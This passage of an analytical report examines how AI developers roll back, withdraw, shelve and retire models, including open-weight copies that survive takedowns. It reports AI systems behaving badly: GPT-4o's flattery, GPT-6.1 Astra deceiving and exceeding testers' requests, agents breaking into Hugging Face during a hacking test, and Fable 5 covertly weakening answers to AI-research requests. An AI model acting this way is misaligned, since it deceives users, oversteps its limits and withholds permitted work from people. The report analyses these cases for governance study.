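The two decisions differ in the way the floodgates effect predicts. When the Raines sued, GPT-4o had been in use for about 15 months and, as it turned out, would stay in use for less than six more. If use was steady, past use was about 2.7 times future use. In Ben-Shahar's model, a company in that position will not voluntarily withdraw a profitable product unless it expects to pay for more than about 73% of injuries anyway. The April update, by contrast, had been in full service for only three days.

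There are other good explanations. OpenAI could restore an earlier version in April, but it had no version of GPT-4o without the alleged fault. Many users were attached to the model. It was also disputed whether the model had caused the deaths, whereas anyone could see the flattery. And once the first suits were in the news, other possible claimants would have learned less from a withdrawal than Ben-Shahar's model assumes.

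### What the reversals cost

In most of the economic models, a company gives up a product more readily when it loses little by doing so. The ten cases broadly fit this, since nearly everything the developers withdrew was free, new or a small part of something larger. Meta, for example, ended the tagging of Instagram accounts but kept the underlying model, Muse Image, which it was preparing to offer to advertisers within weeks, according to PPC Land. But Meta may have dropped only the tagging because critics objected mainly to the use of people's likenesses.

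Anthropic's reversal had a more definite drawback. Fable 5 had been detecting requests for help with building advanced language models and weakening its answers without telling the user. Anthropic agreed to make this visible. In a statement quoted in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), it explained that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust takes time, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests. Anthropic therefore gave up some speed or precision. It kept the limits themselves, and flagged requests now go openly to a less capable model, Opus 4.8.

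These cases don't support the more specific prediction that developers roll back faster than they withdraw. OpenAI began its rollback three days after the update reached everyone. Meta and Google each ended a feature that had no earlier version, Meta in three days and Google in one. This is a poor test, however, because it compares a single rollback of a very popular product with withdrawals of features that had barely started to earn money.

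The rollback fits the finding that companies hesitate over faults they cannot explain, since OpenAI could restore the old version without a diagnosis. It had finished the rollback by April 29 and still called its explanation an "early assessment" on May 2.

### Publicity, severity and lawsuits

In all ten cases, the fault had been publicized before the developer acted, and in most cases outsiders could reproduce it. For its report on Google Earth, NPR reproduced the fault by generating a picture of fires around Kharg Island, the site of an Iranian oil terminal. Sezer and Haksöz's model predicts a quick recall in this situation.

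Grok's image editing does not fit that prediction well. Users could see at once that it would undress people in photographs, and the pictures circulated on the platform that hosted the tool. Yet on January 9 xAI only restricted the tool on X to paying subscribers, and five days later it announced a block on such edits of real people. By then, regulators in several countries were pressing xAI. The response was slow in a case that involved regulatory pressure, but regulators tend to step in when a company has not acted, so we can't tell from the record whether they sped up xAI's response.

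Anthropic may have attracted criticism partly because it disclosed its hidden limits. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that researchers discovered the limits themselves and that the documentation did not disclose them. But Futurism quoted the system card, the technical document that accompanies a model, as stating that the limits would "not be visible to the user." Willison also traced the outcry to that document. If Futurism and Willison are right, a company that had written nothing might have kept its limits hidden for longer. Carmakers in Cho and colleagues' model have a similar incentive to hide suspected defects that outsiders cannot yet see.

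As with ordinary products, greater danger alone did not make these developers act faster. Google took a day to remove a tool that produced misleading pictures, while GPT-4o, the subject of lawsuits alleging deaths, stayed available for months. The most useful comparison is between Meta's tool and Grok's, which both let people make images of someone who had not agreed to it. Grok's produced sexualized images, a graver harm, and xAI acted more slowly than Meta. But the companies also differ in their attitudes to moderation and in how much they feared their critics, who in Meta's case included a Hollywood union, so these cases don't establish that severity caused the delay.

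How quickly developers respond may depend more on how easily a harm can be traced to the model than on how severe it is. In the quick cases, a single output was usually enough to prove the fault, such as a false paper, a historically absurd picture or a screenshot of a fawning reply. The harm alleged against GPT-4o built up over months of private conversation, and outsiders learned the details when families filed their complaints in court. These cases fit the prediction that companies react more slowly to harm that is hard to trace. But a fault that one output can prove is also easy to publicize, so the cases cannot show whether traceability or publicity led to the quick responses. Telling them apart would require a fault that victims could easily trace to the model but outsiders could not reproduce.

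The prediction about liability and candor fits these cases somewhat better. If developers fear that an explanation will help people sue, we would expect them to explain harmless faults more fully than harmful ones. OpenAI wrote at length about an update that had been in service for days, and Anthropic apologized for a practice that had wasted researchers' time and money. Google was more guarded about Gemma, which a senator had accused of defaming her. It said that non-developers had been asking factual questions of a tool meant for developers, but the allegation would have been just as false if a developer had read it. Meta gave only a two-sentence explanation of why it stopped using people's likenesses, a practice that could lead to legal claims.

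The GPT-4o fault is less clearly harmless, because OpenAI's account acknowledged that sycophancy could raise safety concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. A company guided only by fear of lawsuits would probably have left that out. But the admission may have carried little legal risk, since few people could claim harm from those three or four days. Companies also differ in how much they explain in general, and no developer in the table has both a harmless and a harmful fault of the same kind to compare.

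The effect of age is also hard to judge because users usually find an obvious fault soon after launch. Most of the quick cases involved features or updates that had been out for less than a month. This fits the theory that past claims slow a company down and counts against the theory that developers protect new products to save their future sales. Gemma had been available for months and Google still acted within days, though it removed only one route to the model and lost little revenue.

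### Did developers follow one another?

Reversals seem to have clustered in July 2026. Meta dropped its Instagram feature on July 10, and Google dropped its satellite tool on July 31. Snapchat, LinkedIn and YouTube were also turning against low-quality AI content that their own tools had helped create, according to Stan.

Chance is enough to explain why Meta's and Google's withdrawals came so close together. If ten events fell at random between mid-November 2022 and early December 2026, about one of the nine gaps between them would last three weeks or less. The table has one such gap, between these two withdrawals. Developers also released more AI features in 2026 than in 2022, which would bring reversals closer together even if no company reacted to another.

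There is also little sign of the motive that researchers suspected among carmakers, hiding a recall behind a rival's. Google's tool had been public for only a day, so Google cannot have held back a known complaint for three weeks until another company took the blame. A shared cause is more plausible, since both companies had made it easy to fake pictures of real people or places, and an EU law requiring labels on AI-made content was about to take effect on August 2.

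### Reversals that leave no trace

All ten cases became public, and that alone could create some of the patterns in them. Suppose developers face 100 faults in a year, of which outsiders can demonstrate 20 and only the developers know about the other 80. They reverse a model for half the faults in each group but announce the reversal only when the public already knows of the fault. Outsiders would then count ten reversals, all preceded by publicity, and might conclude that publicity causes reversals. But publicity would have made no difference, and the count would miss 40 reversals.

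Developers can easily change a deployed model without outsiders noticing. By May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o that focused on personality and helpfulness, and it admitted that it had not described the April update in enough detail in its release notes. If it had reversed that update on the first evening, few outsiders could have identified what had changed. A patch to the system prompt is even harder to detect, because the model keeps its name and most of its behavior.

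Outsiders may even disagree about which model they tested. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, early testers complained of unproductive loops, tasks that ended too soon and confusing answers. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI believed some of them had missed its last-minute improvements. If so, those testers would have reported faults that customers never met, and an outsider might have mistaken the improvements for a patch made after release.

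Developers can also change their written records. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI altered several test results in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra after publishing it on September 3, 2026. That changed the documentation rather than the model, but anyone reconstructing a fault from a company's web page needs to know when the page was last changed. When Meta added its reversal to its original launch post, it included the time, 3:45 p.m. Pacific on July 10, according to PPC Land.

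The table also omits faults that developers left unfixed, which makes companies seem to respond faster than they do. It has no row for a dangerous behavior that a developer knew about and judged too expensive to fix. GPT-4o suggests what such a case might look like, but outsiders know about it because families sued. Incident databases only partly fill the gap, since many rely on news reports and miss the faults that newspapers miss.

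### Models held back before launch

A developer can avoid a recall by not releasing the model. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what its testers had asked without checking with them. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated* (Gangwar, 2026) says it also failed to follow instructions in internal tests.

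The decision matches what OpenAI promised after it rolled back GPT-4o 17 months earlier. Before that rollback, OpenAI had used tests for deception mostly to track progress, and they had seldom blocked a launch directly, but GPT-6.1 Astra's deception helped to stop its release. The promise may not have been the cause, however, because a model that acts on its own can do far more damage by deceiving its user than a chatbot can by flattering one. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic had also called for slower AI development that month, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

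Economic theory suggests that withholding a model should be easier than recalling one. An unreleased model has no past users who could sue, so in Ben-Shahar's economic model the company's threshold is the same as society's. OpenAI also had GPT-6 Astra in service, so it gave up only the improvement that GPT-6.1 would have brought, as in a rollback. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, only seven weeks after confirming that it had shelved GPT-6.1 (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

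In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, compared the decision to a carmaker's refusal to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison is fair when testing has found the fault. Several of the ten cases might also have been stopped before launch, because critics could foresee the trouble from a description of the product. For example, a tool for making false satellite images was likely to make convincing ones, and FAS's *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* called its ordinary output "deepfake".

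Other faults appear only in use, so a developer may approve a model in good faith and still have to withdraw it later. OpenAI concluded from the GPT-4o episode that its tests would not catch everything and that real-world use helps to reveal subtle problems. Baronchelli wrote in the same collection of comments that groups of AI agents can also behave in ways that tests of each agent alone do not predict, and that the size of the group can change the result.

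Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance program at Oxford, said that training a model to do better on the tests it failed does not necessarily remove the underlying problem. A shelved model's successor can pass those tests and still have the fault, much as Waymo's cars kept driving past school buses after all of them had received the fix. In that case, the developer still needs a way to withdraw the successor.

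A model withheld from the public can still do harm while its developer uses it. In 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and delayed parts of the development and release of GPT-6 Astra, which had not been involved in the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the slowdown possibly the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. The equivalent of a recall for a model in internal use is stopping the agents and cutting off their access, and the public plays no part in noticing the fault.

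Shelved models are probably even less completely documented than withdrawn ones. OpenAI confirmed its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it. When a developer shelves a model the public has never heard of, it has no customers to inform, and the decision may look like an ordinary gap between releases.

A developer can withdraw a hosted model after launch, but with an open-weight model it has to rely largely on delaying the launch. In 2025, OpenAI postponed its first open-weight model in years for more safety testing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," as Samaa TV reported.

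## What happens to users and software when a model disappears

When a developer switches off a hosted model, every product that sends requests to it loses the model at the same moment. Sudden withdrawals are too rare to show how much damage they usually do. But developers regularly retire older models on dates they publish in advance, and those retirements show how well users cope even when they have time to prepare.

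### Software that keeps calling a retired model

Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for changes that dropped a model retired by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The search found 22,555 possible cases in 17,703 projects, dating from 2024 to September 2026. Kim matched 5,139 of them to the developers' retirement schedules, and 3,933 of those concerned models that had already shut down. Two researchers then read a sample of 300 and judged only 62% to be real moves away from a retired model. False matches were more common among changes made before a shutdown, and Kim corrected the main estimates for them.

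The corrected estimate is that 82% of the moves came after the shutdown date. The median move came 158 days after the announcement and 39 days after the shutdown. Of the moves made after the shutdown, only 9% came within a week, 27% within a month and 55% within three months.

The two researchers classed 40% of the genuine late changes as repairs to software in use, 45% as planned changes that mentioned no breakage, and 14% as tidying of lists of model names. Clear repairs after a shutdown therefore made up about a third of all moves, so we can't conclude that four in five applications were broken for weeks. Some of the other projects may have had no active users, and some programmers may have fixed a fault without describing it.

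A request to a retired model normally returns an error, but some applications hid the error from their users. Programmers often write error-handling code so that a failure doesn't crash the application. In 14 of 180 genuine moves (8%), this code had turned the failure into what looked like ordinary output, such as a chatbot's apology, an empty result or demonstration data. One application that identified breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. After an emergency withdrawal, people could keep trusting such answers without knowing that the model was gone.

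Few projects had prepared for a change of model. In 94% of the moves, programmers had to edit the source code because it contained the model's name. The median change added six lines to a simple application, but nearly 700 to one built on a fine-tuned model, which a customer has trained further on its own data. Only 3% of projects already sent their requests through a layer that makes it easier to swap models, and 70% of those still moved late. Among 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, the share of late changes was 73% both for the first retirement and for later ones, though the median delay after shutdown fell from 45 days to 22.

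Kim's sample leaves out companies' private code, where paying customers would probably notice an outage sooner. It also leaves out projects that never recovered, because they made no change to count. These gaps bias the estimate in opposite directions. Popular projects moved as late as obscure ones, which is some evidence that the delays were not confined to neglected hobby code.

### Notice periods and model lifespans

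Longer notice seems to help, but much of the evidence comes from one case. Between 79% and 98% of changes came late after Anthropic's notices of 60 to 114 days, and between 59% and 97% after OpenAI's notices of six to eight months. OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, a set of tools for building assistants, and only 14% of changes came late. Leaving the API meant rewriting code rather than changing a model name, so its users had more reason to plan. Kim's data also ended only about a month after the API closed. If late changes kept arriving at the study's usual pace, the final share would be closer to 37%, still much lower than in any other case with a firm date.

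OpenAI promises customers at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model and at least three months for a specialized variant, but it may give only two weeks for a preview. It makes exceptions when safety or compliance requires a faster retirement. For those cases, an earlier copy of the policy, OpenAI's *Deprecations*, promised "as much notice as reasonably possible." Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, according to its *Model deprecations*, but an older version of the page, *Model Deprecations*, promised at least six months.

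OpenAI appears to have given less than its own minimum notice for GPT-4o. On October 14, 2026, it announced that it would remove the model from the API on January 14, 2027, only three months later. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complained that the shutdown came "without required notice".

People who use a model through a chain of companies may get even less warning. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that resells access to models, emails customers 14 days before a model is retired, though it may adjust this to fit the developer's schedule. Make, which lets customers build automated workflows from other companies' services, warned them in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow using either of two Claude models would fail after that date.

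AI models are retired sooner than most software. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) compiles the retirement schedules of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral for 141 dated versions of text models. The median version stayed in service for 16 months, with developers' medians ranging from 10 months at Google to 18 at OpenAI. These medians account for versions still in service. The final retirement notice came a median of 11 months after release.

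By then most of the spending had gone elsewhere. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many developers' models, the median version had 2.5% of its peak share of revenue left when the notice came and about 1% at shutdown. Most projects in Kim's study could still move late because Kim counts each change once, however small the project, while Zhang and colleagues count revenue. The biggest spenders leave for better models long before the old one closes, and the users who remain are mostly small and slow to switch. Large companies that have tested their systems with a particular model probably take longer than OpenRouter's customers, who can switch by changing one piece of text.

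### Research on models that no longer exist

When a developer retires a model, nobody can repeat the published research that used it. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, used an AI model to find the names of language models in the abstracts of biomedical papers published from 2022 to March 2026. They then looked up the retirement dates of the 50 models that appeared most often, which accounted for 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers. In 41.6% of these mentions, the developer had already retired the model or was due to retire it within two years of publication. In 256 mentions, the developer had retired the model before the paper came out.

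The true share is probably higher, because Wolfrath and colleagues treated GPT-4o and its smaller version as having no retirement date. OpenAI had not yet announced one. The two models account for about 1,430 mentions. The share would rise to 58% if all of those papers had appeared less than two years before January 2027, but some came out earlier. The team's extraction tool ran on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI will remove from its API in January 2027.

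An unannounced withdrawal could do more harm than this, because it could end a study halfway through. It would also take the model away from outside researchers trying to find the fault. Unlike a recalled car, a withdrawn hosted model is available to investigators only if the developer gives them access. Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires a model, researchers lose access for ongoing and comparative studies. It has committed to preserving its models' weights for the long term, so it could at least make a withdrawn model available again for an investigation.

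### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Users attached to the model protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Sam Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026).

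On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave users 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. It said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth, and that newer models now met those needs. It also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates demand if it counts everyone, because only paying users could choose the model. Business customers kept GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI has since given ChatGPT users 30 days' notice for one older model and 90 days' for another.

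*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts, from only 381 accounts, made in the nine days around the first removal. Two researchers coded every post. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described dependence on it for work, and 6% did both. One person who used the model in a creative business called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business".

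Lai concludes that taking away users' choice was a key reason separate complaints became a collective protest. The evidence is that words for lost choice and words for rights tended to appear in the same posts. People angry about losing a choice are likely to mention their rights too, so the result can't show that keeping GPT-4o as an option would have prevented the protest, though that is plausible.

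In a larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the movement until after the final retirement, collecting 61,846 original posts with the hashtag from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-4o mini sorted the posts using a written set of categories, and a post could fall into more than one.

| Posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o (22,879) | Share | Posts that made a demand (27,560) | Share |
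|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or a continuing relationship | 37% | OpenAI should explain and answer for its decisions | 46% |
| The model's style and quality of response | 31% | Restore or keep access | 42% |
| Users' rights | 29% | Stop changing how the model behaves | 21% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% | A fairer transition, with notice and adequate replacements | 12% |
| Support built up through long use | 11% | Compensation or other redress | 1% |

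The percentages are rough. Wu has so far checked only the coding of reasons. On a sample of 200 posts, one human coder agreed moderately well with a majority of five AI models. Like Lai's study, Wu's describes people who chose to protest rather than GPT-4o's users in general.

Some users protested against safety measures short of withdrawal. By late September 2025, ChatGPT was moving some sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, even when the user had picked GPT-4o. Some protesters objected to this kind of switching as part of their demands to stop changing the model's behavior. A developer therefore can't assume that users who would resist losing a model will accept restrictions on part of it. Similarly, studies that Lai reviews found that when the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, users described the change as the death of their companion.

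GPT-4o's sycophancy may also have caused the protest. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports that a critic named Terre thought the model had become so good at pleasing people that they fought its retirement. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) similarly treats the movement as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgment about lost capability. But Lai found many complaints about work. People also protest when a company removes something useful and harmless, so the strength of a protest is poor evidence about whether a model is safe.

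### How dependence changes the recall decision

When a developer withdraws a model, much of the harm falls on customers, who have to repair their software, and on researchers, who lose their studies. A developer that ignores this harm may withdraw a model too readily, which is the error that concerns Henry and colleagues.

Protest can push a developer to keep a model it should withdraw. OpenAI reversed its removal of GPT-4o within days and kept the model for six more months, even as families sued the company over it. OpenAI had not removed the model because of a fault, so it had no safety reason to resist the protest. If a fault had prompted the removal, the same protest would have pressed OpenAI to keep a dangerous product in service.

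Developers may worry too much about losing customers for good, which O'Brien and colleagues list as a reason to hesitate. Among the projects in Kim's study that named their next model, only 8% switched to a different developer's models, and another 16% added a second developer's models alongside the first's. The rate was no higher when the retirement had broken the application. But all of these customers could move to a newer model from the same developer, which they might not be able to do after an emergency.

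A developer can reduce the disruption for everyone by moving users to another model as it switches off the faulty one. OpenAI moved GPT-4o conversations to newer models automatically. In June 2025, it rolled back a less than week-old update to its o4-mini model after its monitoring tools detected more flagged content, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. This was a small case, but OpenAI acted on its own monitoring rather than a public complaint, and it had an earlier version to go back to.

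An invented example shows how much a fallback can matter. Suppose 1,000 applications use a model, and each provides one unit of value a day. A fault causes 500 units of expected harm a day, and the developer needs ten days to fix it. If an older model replaces the faulty one, 900 applications keep 90% of their value and the other 100 fail.

| Action | Value lost over ten days | Harm avoided | Net benefit |
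|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the model off with no fallback | 10,000 | 5,000 | −5,000 |
| Move users to an older model without the fault | 1,900 | 5,000 | 3,100 |
| Move users to an older model that does half the harm | 1,900 | 2,500 | 600 |

Without a fallback, the recall does users twice as much harm as it prevents. With one, it is clearly worthwhile, even if the older model has a milder form of the same fault. Advance notice is no substitute for a fallback. If the developer left the faulty model running for Anthropic's standard 60 days, the model would do 30,000 units of harm, and by Kim's figures most projects would still not have moved off it.

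A fallback model has to be available, though, and each retirement leaves fewer to choose from. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. A developer that retires models quickly may no longer be running the last version without the fault, or may lack the servers to handle all users' traffic on it. Restoring a model from stored weights would take longer than redirecting requests to one already in service.

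API customers also need a fallback that accepts the same requests. Some replacement models reject settings that the old one allowed, so changing the model name alone doesn't always restore service. If the developer redirects requests without telling anyone, the application keeps running on a model that the customer never tested. That may be fine for a holiday planner but dangerous for a tool that reads medical notes. Customers with sensitive uses may prefer that requests fail with an error, provided their own error handling doesn't hide it.

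### From announced retirements to emergencies

Withdrawing a model in an emergency at its peak would put about a hundred times as large a share of OpenRouter's revenue at risk as the median shutdown does. Estimates based on ordinary retirements would therefore greatly understate the damage from a sudden recall.

The typical customer would probably recover faster than the projects in Kim's study. People who use a model at its peak are more likely to be watching their software than those still using it at the end. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading new model entered the ten most-used models of a typical application within about a week of arriving on OpenRouter. The developers of those applications were adding a model they wanted, when they chose to, and many already used several models. Even so, their speed suggests that Kim's median of 39 days is too high an estimate for businesses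 that depend on a model every day.

Losing the notice period might matter little to small projects, since most of them don't use the 60 days they get, but it would matter more to large customers, who use the time to test a replacement. Users attached to a model may object even with notice. Posting about GPT-4o peaked around its announced retirement in February 2026, not after its abrupt removal the previous August, although by February the movement had had six months to organize and the loss looked permanent.

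When a developer retires a model, customers also know that it won't come back. Customers cut off from Fable 5 in June 2026 could not be sure of that, and had to choose between rewriting their software and waiting. A hurried rewrite is wasted if the outage ends in two days, but better than waiting if it lasts two months. A developer can make that choice easier by announcing when it will next decide whether to restore the model, even if it can't yet promise a return date.

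## What can be recalled once weights are public

OpenAI could reverse its sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025 because the model ran on servers the company controlled. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which it released with open weights in August of that year. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts the two releases and reports that users download gpt-oss-120b from the model repository Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. Downloads overstate the number of copies, since one user can download the same file many times.

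Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't recall them once they are public. Z.ai, which helped write the framework, reports that it can roll back a model worldwide within 12 hours, but for its open-weight models this covers only the copies on servers it controls.

### How copies spread

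The developer uploads the weights to a repository, such as Hugging Face or the Chinese site ModelScope. Anyone who downloads the files then has a complete model that works without further contact with the developer. Some people create mirrors by uploading the same files under their own accounts. Others compress the model by storing each weight less precisely, so that it fits on a laptop. Programmers make descendants by fine-tuning the model or merging it with another, and other people copy, compress and fine-tune those in turn. Companies also load the model onto their own servers and sell access to it.

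*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that a model's descendants together usually had more downloads than the model itself, often by a large margin. More than 5% of the language models it examined were at least five steps away from the original model.

The best count of compressed copies comes from *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs. Between January 2024 and March 2026, it found 3,471 models on Hugging Face whose safety training someone had deliberately removed, and 8,164 compressed versions of them, or about 2.4 per model. One producer's 192 models had about 1,800 compressed versions, more than nine each, so the rest averaged about two. The counts are rough because an AI model sorted the pages and nobody checked the results against human judgments.

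At least 1,055 accounts produced such models, but three accounts made 52% of the compressed versions. A repository could therefore disrupt the supply more by acting against a few accounts that compress models than against the same number that produce them. The effect might not last, because compression is largely automated and someone else could take over. One of the three accounts had published 936 compressed versions, and Hugging Face no longer carries its profile or models. 10a Labs reports that copies of these versions remain elsewhere but does not say how many.

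### Who can still act

| Where the model is | Who can act | What they can do | What they cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own page | Developer or repository | Delete the files or post a warning | Files that people have already downloaded |
| Mirrors and compressed copies | Repository | Delete copies and close accounts | Other repositories and private file sharing |
| Fine-tuned descendants | Repository or the descendant's maker | Delete them or rebuild them on a corrected model | Descendants with no recorded parent |
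| A company's paid API | The company running it | Switch the model off for every customer | Customers who also keep their own copy |
| Private computers | The owner | Delete or update the model | Nothing beyond that computer |

A company that sells access to an open-weight model has the same control over its service as the developer of a hosted model. Hugging Face has less, because it mostly distributes files. Users could run only about 6% of its models through its API without hosting them elsewhere, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). Those models could account for a much larger share of use, because popular models may be more likely to have this option.

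No single repository hosts all the copies either. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended models without safeguards. Of these, 43% mentioned Ollama, a tool with its own library of models to run locally, and only 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. Developers and repositories are also often in different countries. Chinese models account for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, an American company, according to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026).

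### Withdrawn models that survived

Microsoft withdrew its language model WizardLM-2 within hours of releasing it in April 2024. The team said it had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output, in a post quoted by Android Authority. By then, several people had downloaded the model and reuploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*.

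OctoAI, a commercial host, had also put WizardLM-2 into service. Its *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* acknowledged Microsoft's withdrawal but still invited readers to try the model. Microsoft had reported only a missing test, not a fault, so a host had little reason to think the model dangerous. A developer that wants other companies to follow its withdrawal probably has to tell them what is wrong with the model.

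Runway, an AI company, removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, nearly two years after its release. The model had become notorious for its use in producing child sexual abuse images, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). A Stanford researcher had called for models that could still produce such images to be withdrawn. Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of models that it no longer actively maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Given the model's age, that may be true, but a company worried about lawsuits would also have reason to describe a withdrawal that way.

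Copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 remain on the same repository. The page *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive* links to a file whose hash, a fingerprint of its contents, matches Runway's original. The page is one user's duplicate of an archive and had three downloads in the latest month on record. A surviving copy may have hardly any users, but anyone can use it if other copies disappear.

In a similar case, Microsoft announced on September 5, 2025, eleven days after releasing the speech generator VibeVoice, that it had removed the code because people had used it "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent." It also took down the weights of the largest version. Someone had uploaded a copy the day before, according to *vibevoice-models*, a page that offers copies of the VibeVoice models. Microsoft had released the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone redistribute it.

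The page's operator reports that the VibeVoice copies still add an audible disclaimer and a hidden watermark to the speech they generate. The operator also lists Microsoft's logging of requests among the safeguards built into the weights, but this is hard to believe because Microsoft can't log requests to a model on someone else's computer.

The largest takedown involved Civitai, a repository for image models. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, it banned models made to reproduce real people. Most were adapters, small files that adjust a larger model, and many had been used to make sexual images without consent. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, and users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports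 that Hugging Face left some up for nearly five months despite several requests to remove them.

If those 5,000 were all the copies, about nine in ten of the deleted models had disappeared from both repositories, a better result than the other cases suggest. But people who archive models probably start with the ones they use most, so the surviving tenth could account for far more than a tenth of the use. The count also leaves out copies on private computers.

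Repositories may also remove only the most conspicuous models. In November 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks. In July, the site had hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed, and many were still there in November.

### How much use remains

Ordinary recalls also leave faulty units in use. Owners miss the notice, sell the car or put off the visit to the dealer, and NHTSA has looked for ways to raise completion rates. But a carmaker has a record of every car it built, and the number left to repair can only fall. If owners bring in 700,000 of a million recalled cars, the maker knows which 300,000 are left. A toymaker knows how many toys it sold but often not who bought them, and toys thrown away years ago count as unrecovered.

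The developer of an open-weight model can't reliably calculate what share of copies a recall has removed, because it doesn't know how many exist and people can make more after the recall. That share would also be a poor measure of the remaining danger, since one surviving copy can supply any number of users, while a faulty heater threatens only one household. The share of use that ends is a better measure, although developers can't observe that directly either.

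Suppose that 70% of a model's use runs through hosts that comply with a withdrawal request, and that half of this use moves to mirrors. The other 30% continues as before, so 30% + 35% = 65% of the use remains. More generally, if a share h of the use runs through complying hosts and a share m of that moves elsewhere, the share remaining is

1 − h(1 − m).

Harmful use may have a lower h and a higher m. People with criminal purposes have reason to avoid companies that log their requests, and many want a version without safeguards, which they may already run themselves. They are also more likely to search for a mirror than a student who can switch to another model. In the following example, 5% of requests are harmful, only 30% of those run through complying hosts, and 90% of that 30% moves to mirrors.

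| Requests a day | All | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the withdrawal | 10,000 | 500 | 9,500 |
| Through hosts that comply | 7,000 | 150 | 6,850 |
| Of those, moved to mirrors | 3,500 | 135 | 3,365 |
| Remaining | 6,500 | 485 | 6,015 |
| Share remaining | 65% | 97% | 63% |

The withdrawal stops 15 harmful requests a day and 3,485 harmless ones. People making harmless requests can probably find a substitute, so the withdrawal may not hurt them much, but it also achieves little.

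The result reverses if most of the harm comes from casual users. If 90% of harmful requests run through complying hosts and only a fifth of those move elsewhere, 28% of all the harmful requests remain. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge in the *International AI Safety Report* that removing a model from repositories is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can still obtain copies. A withdrawal should therefore do more to stop teenagers making fake nude pictures of classmates than to stop a trained group trying to build a weapon.

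Many people can run a small model on a laptop, but the largest open models need expensive hardware, so more of their users probably depend on hosting companies, which can stop offering them. The most capable open-weight models may therefore be the easiest to withdraw from ordinary users, while well-funded groups can keep running them.

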